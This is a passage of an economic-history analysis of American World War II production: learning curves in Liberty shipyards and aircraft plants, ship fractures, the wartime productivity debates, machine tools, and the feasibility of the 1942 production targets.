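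The new equipment may itself have been a product of learning, if managers asked for bigger cranes because building ships had taught them that theirs were too small. Thompson replies that the money followed new orders. Calship won a contract for 109 ships on 16 January 1942, the day the Commission approved the additional prefabrication space. On 16 June the Commission approved the new cranes and ordered 60 more ships. These dates are good evidence that demand caused the spending, but not of why managers chose the equipment they did. Vickery went from yard to yard telling managers what others were doing better, so some of the equipment probably reflected experience, possibly from another yard.

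Thompson then estimated how hours per ship depended on equipment and employment:

ln(hours per ship) = β₀ + β₁ ln(equipment in use) + β₂ ln(hours worked in the yard that month)

He adjusted the hours for quality, and the equipment for how many shifts the yard worked. On his preferred estimates, 1 percent more equipment cut hours per ship by 1.6 percent, while 1 percent more employment raised them by 0.6 percent. He left the first twenty ships out of these estimates and attributed the whole 45 percent fall in hours over those ships to the completion of the yard. Over the rest of the program, he estimated that more equipment cut hours by a further 70 percent and higher employment raised them by 30 percent. The yard also used its capacity more fully for the first hundred ships, but by the end this made no difference. On average, about 5 percent of the reduction was left unexplained, and at most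 10 percent. He concluded that learning could explain almost none of it.

The evidence from the first twenty ships partly supports the view that the early gains came from completing the yard. Calship laid its twentieth keel on 14 January 1942 and delivered that ship 157 days later. It laid the next keel two weeks after the twentieth and delivered that ship in 119 days, about three weeks before the twentieth. Workers can't have learned that much in two weeks, so the later ship probably had better access to cranes and prefabricated sections. But on an 80 percent learning curve, the twentieth ship would take 62 percent fewer hours than the first, a larger fall than the one Thompson wants to explain. Workers were learning during the same months that the yard was being completed, so attributing the whole gain to the yard is an assumption.

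Thompson's estimate for equipment has a more serious problem. He had to infer how much equipment was in use from the dates of the approvals, which he admits involved "creative guesswork." To reduce the effect of errors, he used a method called *instrumental variables*. He predicted the amount of equipment from the date and the number of ships the yard had already built, then related hours per ship to the prediction. This works only if the date and the number of ships affect hours solely through equipment. But the question about learning is whether the number of ships already built affects hours directly. If it does, the method wrongly attributes that effect to equipment.

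The size of the estimate also suggests that this happened, because it implies that doubling both the workforce and the equipment would roughly quadruple output. Large yards may be more efficient than small ones, but probably not by that much. More likely, the equipment figure includes the effect of something else that was increasing, and experience is the obvious candidate.

The same difficulty undermines Rapping's result. At Calship, cumulative output and cumulative investment rose closely together, with a correlation of 0.91 between their logarithms. When Thompson put investment in place of cumulative output in Rapping's equation, he got an effect of about the same size, 0.34 instead of 0.30. One yard's records aren't enough to reliably separate two causes that move together this closely.

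Later in the program they moved together less closely. The Bureau's report identifies yards only by letter, but yard D must be Calship, because it delivered 306 ships and had a record of 406,000 hours. Its hours averaged 413,000 for ships 181 to 190, around the spring of 1943, and 448,000 for ships 291 to 300. By then investment for Liberty production had largely stopped. An 80 percent learning curve would have predicted a fall of about 14 percent. At yard B, which matches Richmond No. 2, hours fell by 12 percent between the twentieth and twenty-ninth groups of ten ships, almost exactly as the same curve predicts. The Calship figures favor Thompson's explanation, though stricter welding and preparations for Victory ships may also have raised hours there. Comparing the two yards properly would require Richmond's investment records.

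### Ships that cracked

On 16 January 1943 the tanker *Schenectady*, one day old, broke nearly in two while moored in calm water at Portland. Thompson calls it a Liberty tanker, but Naval Gazing identifies it as a T2, a different type with similar welded construction. By then eight standard Liberties had suffered fractures serious enough to endanger the ship. More than a tenth of the Liberty fleet eventually fractured. At Calship, 63 of 306 standard ships fractured, and 19 of those fractures were in the most dangerous class.

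Thompson used the Calship records to estimate how a ship's chance of fracture depended on the direct labor hours that went into it, allowing for its length of service and when it was built. Among ships begun before May 1943, the estimated chance of a fracture within two and a half years rose from about zero to nearly one in three as direct labor fell from 1.25 million hours per ship to 350,000. The relationship held when he used a different statistical model and when he controlled for the order in which the ships were built.

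Some yards paid bonuses for fast work, and some welders saved time by filling the gap between plates with loose pieces of iron and putting a thin weld over the top. In April 1943 a Baltimore court convicted one such welder, a minor, and sent him to a reformatory for eighteen months. At Calship, unskilled welders had friends or relatives take their qualifying tests. In early 1942 the American Bureau of Shipping, which coordinated safety inspections, had told the yards that finishing serviceable ships early mattered more than full durability.

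The ships' original design contributed to the fractures along with careless work. After mandatory design changes in spring 1943, the estimated risk for a ship built in 350,000 direct hours fell from about a third to a tenth. If a modest redesign could remove most of the risk, the original design must have made small flaws much more dangerous. Automatic welding may also partly explain the association between low hours and fractures, because it saved labor but weakened some joints in its early use.

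The fractures don't change the productivity figures much. Thompson expressed the repairs and the months out of service as labor hours, and the total never exceeded 3 percent of the hours needed for the first ships. A House subcommittee reported in June 1944 that structural failure had destroyed only five Liberties. Thompson's estimate leaves out the danger to the crews, which can't sensibly be measured in labor hours.

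### How much was experience?

The journal article *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson 2001) makes a more cautious claim than the 1997 working paper. Estimates of the learning rate change when the new investment data are included, and part of the measured productivity gain came at the expense of quality. This claim holds even if learning was more than negligible. It is also easier to defend because it doesn't depend on attributing the first twenty ships entirely to yard construction or on leaving experience out of the equation for the rest.

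Output per worker clearly rose. Yards of very different sizes recorded the increase, and hours per ship fell by well over half at the four largest, even after allowing for their head start. The learning rate of about 20 percent per doubling is less certain. At Calship it includes the effect of at least $13 million of equipment that arrived after the initial approvals, and some of the labor savings produced ships that were more likely to crack. A planner who applied the rate to a new yard without the extra cranes and welding machines would probably overestimate the gains from experience.

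### Did the yards forget?

Some researchers also concluded that the yards lost much of what they had learned. In the usual model, a yard's useful experience decays over time while new production adds to it:

experience this month = λ × experience last month + ships built this month

If λ is 1, the yard keeps all its experience. If λ is 0.9, it loses a tenth of its experience every month. A yard that builds 12 ships a month would then never have more experience than the equivalent of 120 ships, because at that level the monthly loss equals the 12 ships it gains. Hours per ship would then stop falling even though production continued.

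Hours stopped falling, or rose, at some yards. At yard C, which matches the Oregon yard, they rose from 300,000 for ships 281 to 290 to 464,000 for the last ten. The yard was probably changing over to other ships at the time, which would have disrupted the work, so the rise isn't necessarily evidence of forgetting.

In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) used archival data to account for changes in the mix of ships. He estimated a much lower rate of forgetting than earlier studies had, and the rate may well be zero. By December 1944, workers had been drifting away from Pacific Coast yards for more than a year. If the yards lost little knowledge despite these departures, much of what they had learned was probably built into their layouts, equipment and procedures, where new workers could use it.

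## How much of the wartime gain came from experience?

Experience probably explains about half of the fall in the cost of making a typical American weapon during the war. That estimate comes from the broadest study of the question, which covers hundreds of products and found wide differences between them. A study of aircraft plants also found that building more made factories more efficient, but attributed this more to the pressure of orders than to the number of aircraft a plant had already built. Manufacturing as a whole seems to have become less productive over the same years.

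### Orders followed efficiency

A falling learning curve doesn't prove that building more units makes them cheaper, because lower costs can also cause higher output. Suppose the cost of a product falls 10 percent a year because outside firms keep improving the machine tools, and buyers respond by ordering so much more that cumulative output doubles every two years. Costs will then fall 19 percent with each doubling, almost exactly matching the 80 percent curve, although the makers have learned nothing. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) describes a simulation by Thompson in which costs depended only on time and chance, yet a standard regression still showed an effect of experience.

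Wartime buyers didn't respond to prices in the usual way, but they did notice which plants delivered. In *Learning by Necessity* (2023), the economist Ethan Ilzetzki found that aircraft production lines with high output per hour 16 months before Germany's surrender had built more aircraft in total by the surrender. Lines that gained experience faster had already been more productive over the preceding year, and in the months afterwards their productivity, if anything, fell relative to other lines. If experience had caused the gains, productivity should have risen after the extra output.

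Steady growth creates another problem. Economists often write the learning curve with an added term for time:

log(cost) = a − b × log(cumulative output) − g × time

*b* measures learning and *g* measures improvements that would have happened anyway. Suppose a plant's cumulative output doubles every six months and its hours per unit fall by 20 percent over the same period. Learning alone would produce this pattern, and so would a 20 percent improvement every six months that had nothing to do with output. No amount of data from a period of steady growth can separate the two, because the logarithm of cumulative output rises in a straight line over time.

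Wartime production partly avoids both problems. Battlefield needs determined most of the demand, and output rose steeply, leveled off and then fell, so experience did not build up at a steady rate over time. Production of Ford's M-20 armored car, for example, began in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month that September and had dropped sharply by the following spring. Hours per car still fell more or less continuously. Plotted against cumulative output on logarithmic scales, they form roughly a straight line, as the learning curve predicts.

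### Half experience, half time

Lafond and colleagues assembled three sets of data. The first contains 152 monthly series on labor productivity for ships, aircraft and vehicles. The vehicle figures come from Ford's archives. The second gives the change in unit cost over the war for more than 500 military products, which they calculated from an official handbook of munitions output and a price handbook they found in the National Archives. The third contains contract price indices for ten categories.

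They also had to estimate how many units manufacturers had made before the records began, because making 100 more units doubles a total of 100 but raises a total of 10,000 by only 1%. Earlier studies usually made this estimate by assuming that output had grown at a constant rate. Lafond and colleagues used historical production figures where they could.

They found that experience and the time trend contributed roughly equally to the fall in costs. The journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), also reports that the two contributed "in roughly similar proportions." This is an average across products, some of which became much cheaper with experience while others hardly did.

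The equal split depends on how fast wartime output grew, so forecasters can't assume it for other ramps. In the equation above, experience lowers costs by *b* for each unit increase in the logarithm of cumulative output, while time lowers them by *g* a year however much is produced. Experience will therefore account for most of the fall in costs in a program whose cumulative output doubles every month, and time will account for most of it in a program that has leveled off.

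Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that the experience term captures anything that grows along with a product's output, including research and better equipment, so some of the new cranes in the Liberty ship yards would count as experience. The time trend is meant to capture progress from outside, but many wartime factories got their machine tools and moving lines because the government had ordered so much. Some of the improvement that came with time might not have happened without those orders.

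### Using military strategy as an experiment

Ilzetzki dealt with the favoritism in procurement more directly. He used the monthly reports that aircraft makers sent to the Army, which checked them often. The reports cover 61 plants and 83 models in 204 combinations, of which he dropped the smallest. For each combination, they give the labor hours that went into the last aircraft delivered that month, including work done by subcontractors.

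The reports also list the floor space each plant used, so Ilzetzki could estimate *total factor productivity*, which is output relative to labor and capital combined. This measure doesn't change if a plant doubles its output by doubling both its workforce and its buildings.

He then needed a source of demand that did not depend on how well a particular plant was doing. He sorted aircraft into six broad types, such as bombers, fighters and trainers, and predicted each line's output from the output of all the other lines making the same type. Efficiency may have influenced which bomber plant got an order, but military strategy determined whether the country needed more bombers or more fighters. In August 1943, for example, American bombers raided Schweinfurt in Germany, beyond the range of their fighter escorts, and 60 of the 376 were lost. The losses settled the argument over whether bombers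 needed escorts and added to the demand for fighters, however well the fighter plants were run.

Ilzetzki compared each line with the others in the same month and with its own average. In the working paper, a line that received 1 percent more demand raised its output per hour over the following year by about a third of a percent more than the others. This estimate has changed between versions. Ilzetzki's July 2021 slides gave 0.2 percent for total factor productivity, and the online appendix to the published article, *Learning by Necessity* (2024), gives about 0.5 percent for both total factor productivity and output per hour. At face value, the published figure means that doubling the demand on a plant would cut its hours per aircraft by about 30 percent. Its margin of error runs from roughly 0.25 to 0.75 percent, which includes the working paper's estimate.

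The published result depends entirely on using military strategy to predict demand. When Ilzetzki relates productivity directly to each line's own output, with the same controls, the effect is 0.03 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. He suggests that officials sometimes steered orders toward towns with spare workers, where plants may have been less efficient, and that this masked the benefit of higher output. That is plausible, but it means the bias from procurement decisions could run in either direction. In his *Discussion* of an early draft, Chodorow-Reich (2021) listed "causality in all directions" among the difficulties of the subject.

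Output and productivity at plants making the same type of aircraft might also have risen together for reasons other than strategy. The three B-17 makers, for example, shared drawings and improvements through their joint committee. In the published version, the effect remains positive after Ilzetzki controls for productivity growth at the other plants making the same type.

Factories might also have looked more productive because they left more work to the modification centers. Ilzetzki checked this for the few centers that served a single plant and found almost no relationship between growth in a center's workforce and growth in productivity at its factory. The sample is small, with about 150 monthly observations, but it is some evidence against this explanation.

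### Plants under pressure

Ilzetzki's main finding, which he calls "learning by necessity," is that higher demand raised output per hour more at plants that were already working close to their limits. He measured how close by comparing a plant's actual hours with the hours it would have worked if its busiest shift had run around the clock, all week. By this measure the median plant reached 52 percent at the end of 1942, compared with about 35 percent in peacetime. In the published version, 1 percent more demand raised output per hour by 0.28 percent at the less busy half of plants and by 0.52 percent at the busier half.

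He explains that overtime makes better methods more valuable. Suppose a plant has enough workers to build 100 aircraft a month on a 40-hour week and can't hire more. A new method would cut the hours per aircraft by a quarter. At 100 aircraft a month, it would save 10 paid hours per worker each week by shortening the week from 40 hours to 30. If orders rise to 120, the old method needs a 48-hour week, and with the last eight hours at time and a half, the plant pays each worker for 52. The new method needs only 36, so it saves 16 paid hours. A 20 percent increase in orders has raised the saving by 60 percent. At a plant with twice as many workers, the same increase in orders would raise the saving by only 20 percent, because nobody would be on overtime.

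The difference between busy and less busy plants is less certain than the effect of demand itself. When Ilzetzki uses each plant's activity a year earlier instead of at the beginning of the war, his estimate of the difference is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The busier plants were also about six years older on average, and when he controls for age, his method of predicting demand works poorly. From January 1943 to January 1945, the less busy plants improved slightly more overall, though the gap could be due to chance.

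Ilzetzki identifies three things plants did to meet demand. They replaced hand assembly with production lines and interchangeable parts. Newspaper and company reports suggest that plants with high demand were more likely to do this, but only if they were already busy. Plants also sent more work to other sites, and the share of assembly hours that the median plant moved to feeder plants rose from about 10 percent to 30 percent after Pearl Harbor. Finally, managers tried to reduce absence and resignations. After a rise in demand, absence rose less at plants with long working weeks than at those with shorter ones.

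The working paper's estimates of the size of the effect on absence are hard to believe. It reports that plants with shorter weeks lost roughly 6 percent of their hours to absence in the six months after a 1 percent rise in demand. Six percent was about the average absence rate in the whole industry, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

At Boeing's Seattle plant, for example, managers abolished the central stockroom for finished parts and kept only eight to ten days' supply in small bins near the work, according to Ilzetzki's summary of Mishina's research. They also divided subassembly into more, smaller sections. Output per hour rose 240 percent between Pearl Harbor and the end of the war, even though many of the skilled craftsmen who built the early B-17s had enlisted or become supervisors. Most of the people who set the plant's records had been in a factory for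 a year or two, so much of what Boeing had learned was probably built into the plant, as in the shipyards.

At the North American plant in Kansas City, a new manager divided the bomber into smaller subassemblies and gave workers an extra weekday off in rotation. Absenteeism fell from 8.2 percent in early 1943 to 3.2 percent in 1945, and output per hour nearly tripled. Bell built hundreds of houses next to its new bomber plant in Marietta, Georgia, and ran buses from up to sixty miles away. Output per hour there rose sevenfold from early 1944 to the end of the war, though from a very low level.

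### Manufacturing as a whole

The economic historian Alexander Field finds in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* that total factor productivity in manufacturing fell by 3.7 percent a year from 1941 to 1944 and by 5.1 percent a year from 1941 to 1945. By the end of the war, factories were getting about a fifth less output from the same labor and capital than in 1941, and in 1948 they were still getting nearly a tenth less. Field argues that the emphasis on learning by doing has obscured the war's negative effects.

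Both findings can be true, because workers can improve rapidly at a new job while still producing less than they did at the old one. Suppose 100 workers each make $100 worth of civilian goods a week, or $10,000 in total. Forty of them switch to bombers, and at first they produce only $30 worth each. Total output falls to $7,200. A year later the bomber workers have doubled their productivity to $60, but total output is still only $8,400.

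The example also shows that measured productivity depends heavily on the value statisticians assign to a bomber. If they doubled that value, the same workers would be producing $10,800 in the second year, more than before the war. A bomber had no market price, so any estimate of wartime productivity depends partly on such a judgment.

Field's figures include losses that a learning curve leaves out. The curve begins with the first unit, so it misses the months when a car plant tore out its old line and waited for new tools. Ilzetzki only compares aircraft plants with one another, so his method also can't detect losses that hit all of them at once, such as those caused by a shortage of materials.

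Productivity in the aircraft industry rose despite any such losses. By Ilzetzki's totals, labor hours and floor space each grew about two and a half times during the war, while the number of aircraft grew three and a half times. Output grew much more by weight, because the average aircraft got bigger. But the industry drew workers and materials away from factories where people already knew how to make their products, and the decline Field found includes the resulting losses.

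The slow recovery after 1945 suggests that much of what workers had learned was of little use once they stopped making weapons. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting*, a study of a later commercial aircraft maker, found that the company's production experience faded over time and only partly carried over from one generation of aircraft to the next. Presumably much less carried over from making bombers to making refrigerators.

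### Does building faster mean learning faster?

A plant can learn faster by building more if it learns only from experience, but not if its improvement depends on time.

Suppose a plant has built 1,200 aircraft at a steady 100 a month, and each now takes 20,000 direct labor hours. If it continues at this rate, it will have built 2,400 after another year, and the hours per aircraft will have fallen 20 percent, to 16,000. If it instead doubles its rate to 200 a month, it will have built 3,600 after a year. The table gives the hours per aircraft at that point and the number of workers needed to build 200 a month if each works 200 hours a month.

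| What lowers the hours | Hours per aircraft after a year | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Time only | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Experience and time equally | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Experience only | 14,000 | 14,000 |
| Time, plus demand at a less busy plant (Ilzetzki, 0.28) | 13,200 | 13,200 |
| Time, plus demand at the average plant (Ilzetzki, 0.5) | 11,300 | 11,300 |

If experience is all that matters, the faster plant reaches 16,000 hours in six months instead of twelve. If experience and time matter equally, it takes about eight and a half months. After a full year, though, the faster plant's hours are only 6 to 12 percent lower than at the old rate, because doubling the rate of output doesn't double total output.

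The last two rows are more optimistic but less reliable, because they apply estimates from modest changes in demand to a doubling. They also assume that the 20 percent fall at the steady rate would have happened regardless of output.

On every view, the plant needs many more workers to double its output. It started with 10,000 and would need 20,000 to double immediately, before anyone had learned anything. After a year it would still need at least 11,300, compared with 8,000 if it had stayed at 100 a month. Willow Run's labor hours per pound fell more steeply than those of most bomber plants, but it still needed tens of thousands of workers.

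The evidence on individual plants doesn't clearly favor one view. Mishina found that productivity at Seattle stopped growing when Boeing cut back production, which suggests that rising output drove the growth. Lafond and colleagues did not find this pattern across their wider data, and the armored car is a clear exception to it. The Douglas plant in Santa Monica more than doubled its output per hour between 1942 and 1945 while its scale stayed roughly constant, so plants could evidently improve without speeding up. One innovation at Santa Monica was a three-dimensional cutaway drawing that workers could follow without much training.

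Experience and current output may also be hard to separate because plants lose experience over time. Ilzetzki cites Benkard's estimate that the loss is about 5 percent a month. As in the shipyard model, that would cap a plant's useful experience, here at 20 months' worth of output. Doubling output would double the cap, so hours per plane would stay lower for as long as the higher rate lasted. Ilzetzki says his results may be consistent with this kind of learning by doing.

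Some parts of a ramp-up took time regardless of how many aircraft a plant was building. New floor space typically came into use about nine months after aircraft companies spent the money on it. A plant that had filled its floor could send work to feeder plants or add shifts in the meantime, but its managers had to order the next building long before they had enough experience on the line to know how much space they would need.

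## How quickly did American war production as a whole grow?

American output of weapons doubled about every ten months between 1939 and 1944, and most of the growth came before the end of 1943. The economist Raymond Goldsmith estimated in 1946 that the country made $0.6 billion of combat munitions in 1939 and $42 billion in 1944, both in 1944 prices, a 70-fold rise. The weight of aircraft produced rose 64-fold over the same period.

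The table gives output by year, with the annual multiplier in brackets. The munitions figures are Goldsmith's estimates, in billions of 1944 dollars. The tank totals up to 1943 come from *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek, 2026), a study of how car makers converted to war work. The other figures are rounded official counts, and the 1945 counts for aircraft and tanks stop in the summer.

| Year | Military aircraft | Airframe weight (million lb) | Tanks | Merchant ships (million gross tons) | Munitions |
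|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2,200 | no figure | almost none | 0.38 | 0.6 |
| 1940 | 6,000 (2.7) | 23 | 331 | 0.53 (1.4) | 1.5 (2.5) |
| 1941 | 19,400 (3.2) | 81 (3.5) | 4,052 (12) | 1.03 (2.0) | 4.5 (3.0) |
| 1942 | 47,800 (2.5) | 275 (3.4) | 24,997 (6.2) | 5.48 (5.3) | 20 (4.4) |
| 1943 | 85,900 (1.8) | 650 (2.4) | 29,497 (1.2) | 11.45 (2.1) | 38 (1.9) |
| 1944 | 96,300 (1.1) | 950 (1.5) | 17,565 (0.6) | 9.29 (0.8) | 42 (1.1) |
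| 1945 | about 47,000 | no figure | 11,968 | 5.84 (0.6) | no figure |

Munitions output grew fastest in 1942. Tank output grew 12-fold in 1941, but from a very low base, since the Army had built only 35 tanks between 1920 and 1935 and the country was still making very few in 1940. The average military airframe weighed about 3,800 pounds in 1940 and about 9,900 in 1944, so aircraft output grew faster by weight than by number. Heavy bombers were the extreme case, with Army deliveries rising from 181 in 1941 to 2,241 in 1942, 8,695 in 1943 and 13,057 in 1944.

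American war production peaked in late 1943 and early 1944, according to Alan Gropman's *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, when the United States was making almost as many munitions as its allies and enemies combined. Growth stopped mainly because the armed forces had enough. *Time* reported that output of tanks and other combat vehicles fell 11 percent in October 1943, as planned, while war production as a whole rose 5 percent. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the country could have made more munitions in 1944, but the services didn't need them. The government cut its aircraft programs that year, and employment in the plants the air arm supervised fell by more than a fifth. The production record therefore doesn't show how much American factories could have made.

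### The head start before Pearl Harbor

War production was already tripling each year before the United States entered the war, partly because foreign governments had paid for some of the first new factories. In November 1938 Roosevelt called for 10,000 military planes. According to *The Definition of Policies*, another chapter of the official history, his main aim seems to have been building up the industry until it could supply France and Britain. Congress funded a smaller program meant to give the Air Corps 5,500 planes.

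France and Britain had begun ordering planes that spring, and by September 1939 they had bought more than 1,500, most of them trainers or outdated models. American neutrality law then stopped deliveries until November, when Congress let warring countries buy arms if they paid cash and used their own ships. In April and May 1940 the two governments ordered about 6,000 combat planes. Britain took over the French orders when France fell, and by autumn it planned to buy more than 14,000 planes in all.

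The two governments also put about $123 million into plant extensions and faster production by February 1941. This was about 3 percent of what aircraft plants eventually cost, but it roughly quadrupled the country's capacity to make aircraft engines, mostly before the American program began in June 1940. The official historians think the orders may have brought the peak of aircraft production forward by as much as a year. Secretary of War Henry Stimson went further in February 1941, saying that without them the country would have had "only a small fraction" of its aircraft plants. Congress was then debating Lend-Lease, the program to supply Britain with weapons on credit, so he had reason to stress how much British orders had helped.

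A second early measure, the *educational order*, had mixed results. From 1938 Congress allowed the Army to place these small contracts, which let a company learn to make a weapon before it was needed in large numbers. Winchester estimated that such an order let it start full production of the M1 rifle a year sooner. But the Army placed only two for tanks, which did little good, and the Air Corps received no money for them until 1940.

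On 16 May 1940, with German armies advancing through France, Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes. He said he wanted the country to be able to make at least 50,000 planes a year, and separately proposed a program to give the Army and Navy 50,000 planes. Some accounts therefore treat the number as a yearly rate and others as a total. The official historians treat it as an annual goal, which fits the factory plans that followed. At the time of the speech, the industry could make at most about 15,000 planes a year. It made nearly 50,000 in 1942 and well over 50,000 in 1943.

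### Who paid for the factories

Few American companies would build on that scale with their own money. Aircraft makers said that under existing tax rules they would need 16 to 20 years to write off a new plant, which might be useless once the emergency ended. In October 1940 Congress cut this to five years. Many companies and banks still refused the remaining risk, so the government usually built the plant itself, through the Defense Plant Corporation, and leased it to a company to run. By February 1941 federal money for new plants was almost ten times private investment, and over the whole war the government paid 89 percent of the cost of aircraft plants.

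Machinery and equipment accounted for about 61 percent of what the air arm spent on plants, and construction and alterations for 35 percent. Between January 1941 and December 1943, the floor space of airframe plants grew about sixfold, from 17.9 to 110.4 million square feet. Annual airframe output, measured by weight, grew nearly twelvefold from 1941 to 1944, so each square foot was producing almost twice as much.

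### A transfer that could happen only once

Munitions output can rise because an economy produces more, or because it uses more of what it produces for war:

munitions output = total output × share of output that goes to munitions

Goldsmith's figure for munitions rose about 33-fold from 1939 to 1942, while industrial production as a whole less than doubled. Time reported that industrial production in January 1943 was 89 percent above its 1939 level, and production experts thought it could rise only about another 10 percent. Growth in industry therefore accounts for a factor of just under 2, and the shift from other goods to weapons accounts for a factor of about 18. This split is approximate, but no plausible correction would make industrial growth the larger factor.

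Output of basic industrial materials grew even less. It rose by about a third from 1939 to 1941 and then hardly changed in 1942, when munitions output more than quadrupled. Factories were making different products from roughly the same supply of materials.

The first source of growth was idle workers and factories. About 8 million Americans were out of work in 1940, and most aircraft plants had been running little more than one shift. Airframe plants employed 59,000 people in 1940 and 939,000 three years later. This 16-fold rise accounted for most of the 28-fold growth in the weight of their output. By June 1943 only 100,000 people nationwide were receiving unemployment benefits, down from 553,000 a year earlier.

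The second source was a cut in civilian goods. In 1939 the car industry used 18 percent of the country's steel, half its rubber and nearly a tenth of its aluminum. In spring 1941 the government's production office persuaded car makers to cut output by 20 percent from August. A rival agency then announced a 50 percent cut without consulting the production office, and the two settled on about 43 percent over the following year. Before August, car makers stockpiled steel and built cars at record rates, and the planners calculated the cuts from those rates. The government stopped production of passenger cars after January 1942. By the end of that year, about 60 orders limited the output of nearly 1,000 consumer products.

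Federal spending rose nearly fivefold as a share of GDP, from about 9 percent before the war to about 44 percent at its peak. Another fivefold increase would have required more than twice the country's entire output. Once spending reached that level, war production could grow only about as fast as the economy, so the 4.4-fold growth of 1942 could not have continued even if the armed forces had wanted more.

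### Converting the car industry

The car industry had the largest stock of machinery that could be converted to war production, but it converted late. In 1940 it delivered war products worth $142 million, less than 5 percent of the value of its cars and trucks. In 1941 it delivered $933 million worth, or 25 percent, but more than half of that was military vehicles and their parts, which required little conversion.

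Nobody knew how much of the car industry could switch to making weapons. In December 1940 Walter Reuther of the United Auto Workers proposed that it use its spare capacity to build 500 fighters a day, without cutting car production. At the peak in March 1944, all American factories made about 340 military aircraft per working day, though many of these were much larger than fighters. The car companies said that only 10 or 15 percent of their machine tools could make munitions, while machine tool makers and union leaders said 50 percent. In June 1942, a few months after car production ended, 66 percent of the tools were in use for war work.

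The companies' estimate was clearly too low. Truman's committee noted that they changed their minds about it only after the government had made it impossible to build cars. But companies could use a car plant's tools without using the plant itself. Of the defense work that car companies had scheduled by October 1941, 62 percent was to go into new factories. The government had paid for these because no company would give up its place in the car market unless its competitors did the same.

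Tank production also went mainly to new plants. William Knudsen, the former General Motors president who ran the government's production effort, doubted that car plants could accommodate the different layout that tanks required, so he asked Chrysler to design a tank factory from scratch. Builders started the Detroit Tank Arsenal in September 1940 and finished it in April 1941, but it was not fully operational until early 1942. Chrysler needed 1,000 machine tools and 8,500 special fixtures to start making its first model, the M3, and had barely begun production when the Army replaced the design with the M4. This plant and another, run by the Fisher Body division of General Motors, built over 40 percent of American tanks.

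Aircraft engines are the best test of conversion, because car companies already made engines. According to the official historians, converting a car-engine factory to full production of aircraft engines took about 23 months, as long as building a new engine plant, because the special machinery took about as long to make as a new building. Ford needed 8,128 new machine tools for its aircraft engines. Once the tools were in place, the car industry made well over half of the aircraft engines that the country produced during the war. Conversion saved time in other kinds of work, and output rose quickly in plants that had the equipment. According to Time, General Motors raised its munitions output 45 percent in the second quarter of 1942, a rate that would double it in under six months.

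### Machine tools

Machine tools are powered machines, such as lathes, milling machines and grinders, that cut metal into shape. They are the closest wartime case of capital goods making capital goods, because every weapons plant needed them and so did the factories that built them.

In 1940 most American machine tools came from about 200 firms with, on average, fewer than 100 employees each. Many of the owners feared bankruptcy if they expanded and orders then stopped. Demand rose in almost every war industry at once, and delivery times stretched to between six and twelve months. Contractors made the delays worse because they typically ordered tools only after they had signed the contract for the finished weapon, often when they already needed the tools. Some companies also hoarded tools that other plants could have used.

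The Defense Plant Corporation solved much of this by ordering tools before it knew who would need them. Its first large purchase, in May 1941, was for $235 million, and its orders peaked at $1.36 billion in 1942. Toolmakers then had a guaranteed buyer, and weapons makers could draw on a common pool of tools. The value of tools shipped rose as follows.

| Year | Machine tools shipped (about, $ million) | Annual multiplier |
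|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 200 | |
| 1940 | 440 | 2.2 |
| 1941 | 775 | 1.8 |
| 1942 | 1,320 | 1.7 |
| 1943 | 1,180 | 0.9 |
| 1944 | 500 | 0.4 |

Machine tool shipments grew 6.6-fold in three years, doubling about every 13 months, while munitions output grew 33-fold. Munitions output could grow faster than tool shipments because tools last for years, so each year's shipments added to the existing stock. Factories also ran their tools for more hours and moved them from civilian to military work.

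Demand for machine tools collapsed after 1942 because the tools last for years. Suppose a weapons program needs 500,000 tools and toolmakers ship 250,000 a year. After two years the program has all the tools it needs and orders only replacements, even if weapons output stays at its peak. Officials noticed the first surpluses of machine tools in 1942, and these were substantial by the middle of 1943. By then, about eighteen months after Pearl Harbor, a shortage of tools no longer held back war production in general, though some plants still waited for special ones. In late 1943, Chrysler's aircraft-engine plant in Chicago had only three-quarters of the 7,000 tools it needed.

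The wartime figures do not show how fast toolmakers could have expanded if they had used the tools they built to make more tools, because most of those tools went to weapons plants. The firms also had good reason to expect the boom to end, as it did.

### Were the 1942 targets possible?

In January 1942 Roosevelt asked for 60,000 aircraft, 45,000 tanks and 8 million tons of merchant ships that year. According to Wanek, officials estimated that his program would cost $50 to $55 billion in 1942, while a government study shortly before had concluded that the economy could sustain $40 to $45 billion. For 1943 the armed services asked for $110 billion.

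Economists at the War Production Board, among them Simon Kuznets and Robert Nathan, argued that targets this high would reduce output. Suppose there is enough steel for 100 tanks, but the Army orders 150 and divides the steel equally among the factories. Each factory gets two-thirds of the steel it needs. If every tank is missing a part as a result, the country has 150 unfinished tanks, whereas an order for 100 would have produced 100 complete ones. Building factories and shipyards too early also reduces weapons output, because it uses up steel that could have gone into weapons.

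General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply services, scornfully rejected the economists' report and recommended hiding it from thoughtful people. Officers like him worried that a lower target would become an excuse to produce less. But after several rounds of revision in late 1942, the services and the Board reduced the 1943 program to about $80 billion.

The results of 1942 partly support the economists. Shipyards met Roosevelt's target, delivering just over 8 million deadweight tons, a measure of how much the ships could carry. Aircraft makers reached 80 percent of their target, and tank makers 56 percent. In November more than 10,000 tanks were behind schedule because there was not enough steel for their tracks, the kind of imbalance the economists had warned about. But the Army had also decided that it needed fewer tanks, so production problems were not the only reason for the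 shortfall.

The country had also built more plants than it could use. By 1943 the 16 tank plants could make 7,705 tanks a month, but output peaked at about 4,000, and four of the plants closed by the end of the year. The new bomber plants at Tulsa, Fort Worth, Kansas City and Omaha were running at 20 percent of capacity or less in December 1942, although they had only just started production. The earlier study's capacity estimates seem to have been too low for 1942 and about right for 1943. War spending came to about $52 billion in 1942, well above the $45 billion the study had called sustainable, and to about $85 billion in 1943. Rising prices explain some of the difference, and the totals may not cover exactly the same things.

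### Synthetic rubber

Rubber was among the programs competing for scarce equipment and among the slowest to reach full output. Before the war, about 90 percent of American rubber came from plantations in Southeast Asia, which Japan captured in early 1942. In 1941 the government had decided on synthetic rubber plants that would make only 40,000 tons a year. After Pearl Harbor it raised the goal to 400,000 tons and, within months, to more than 800,000.

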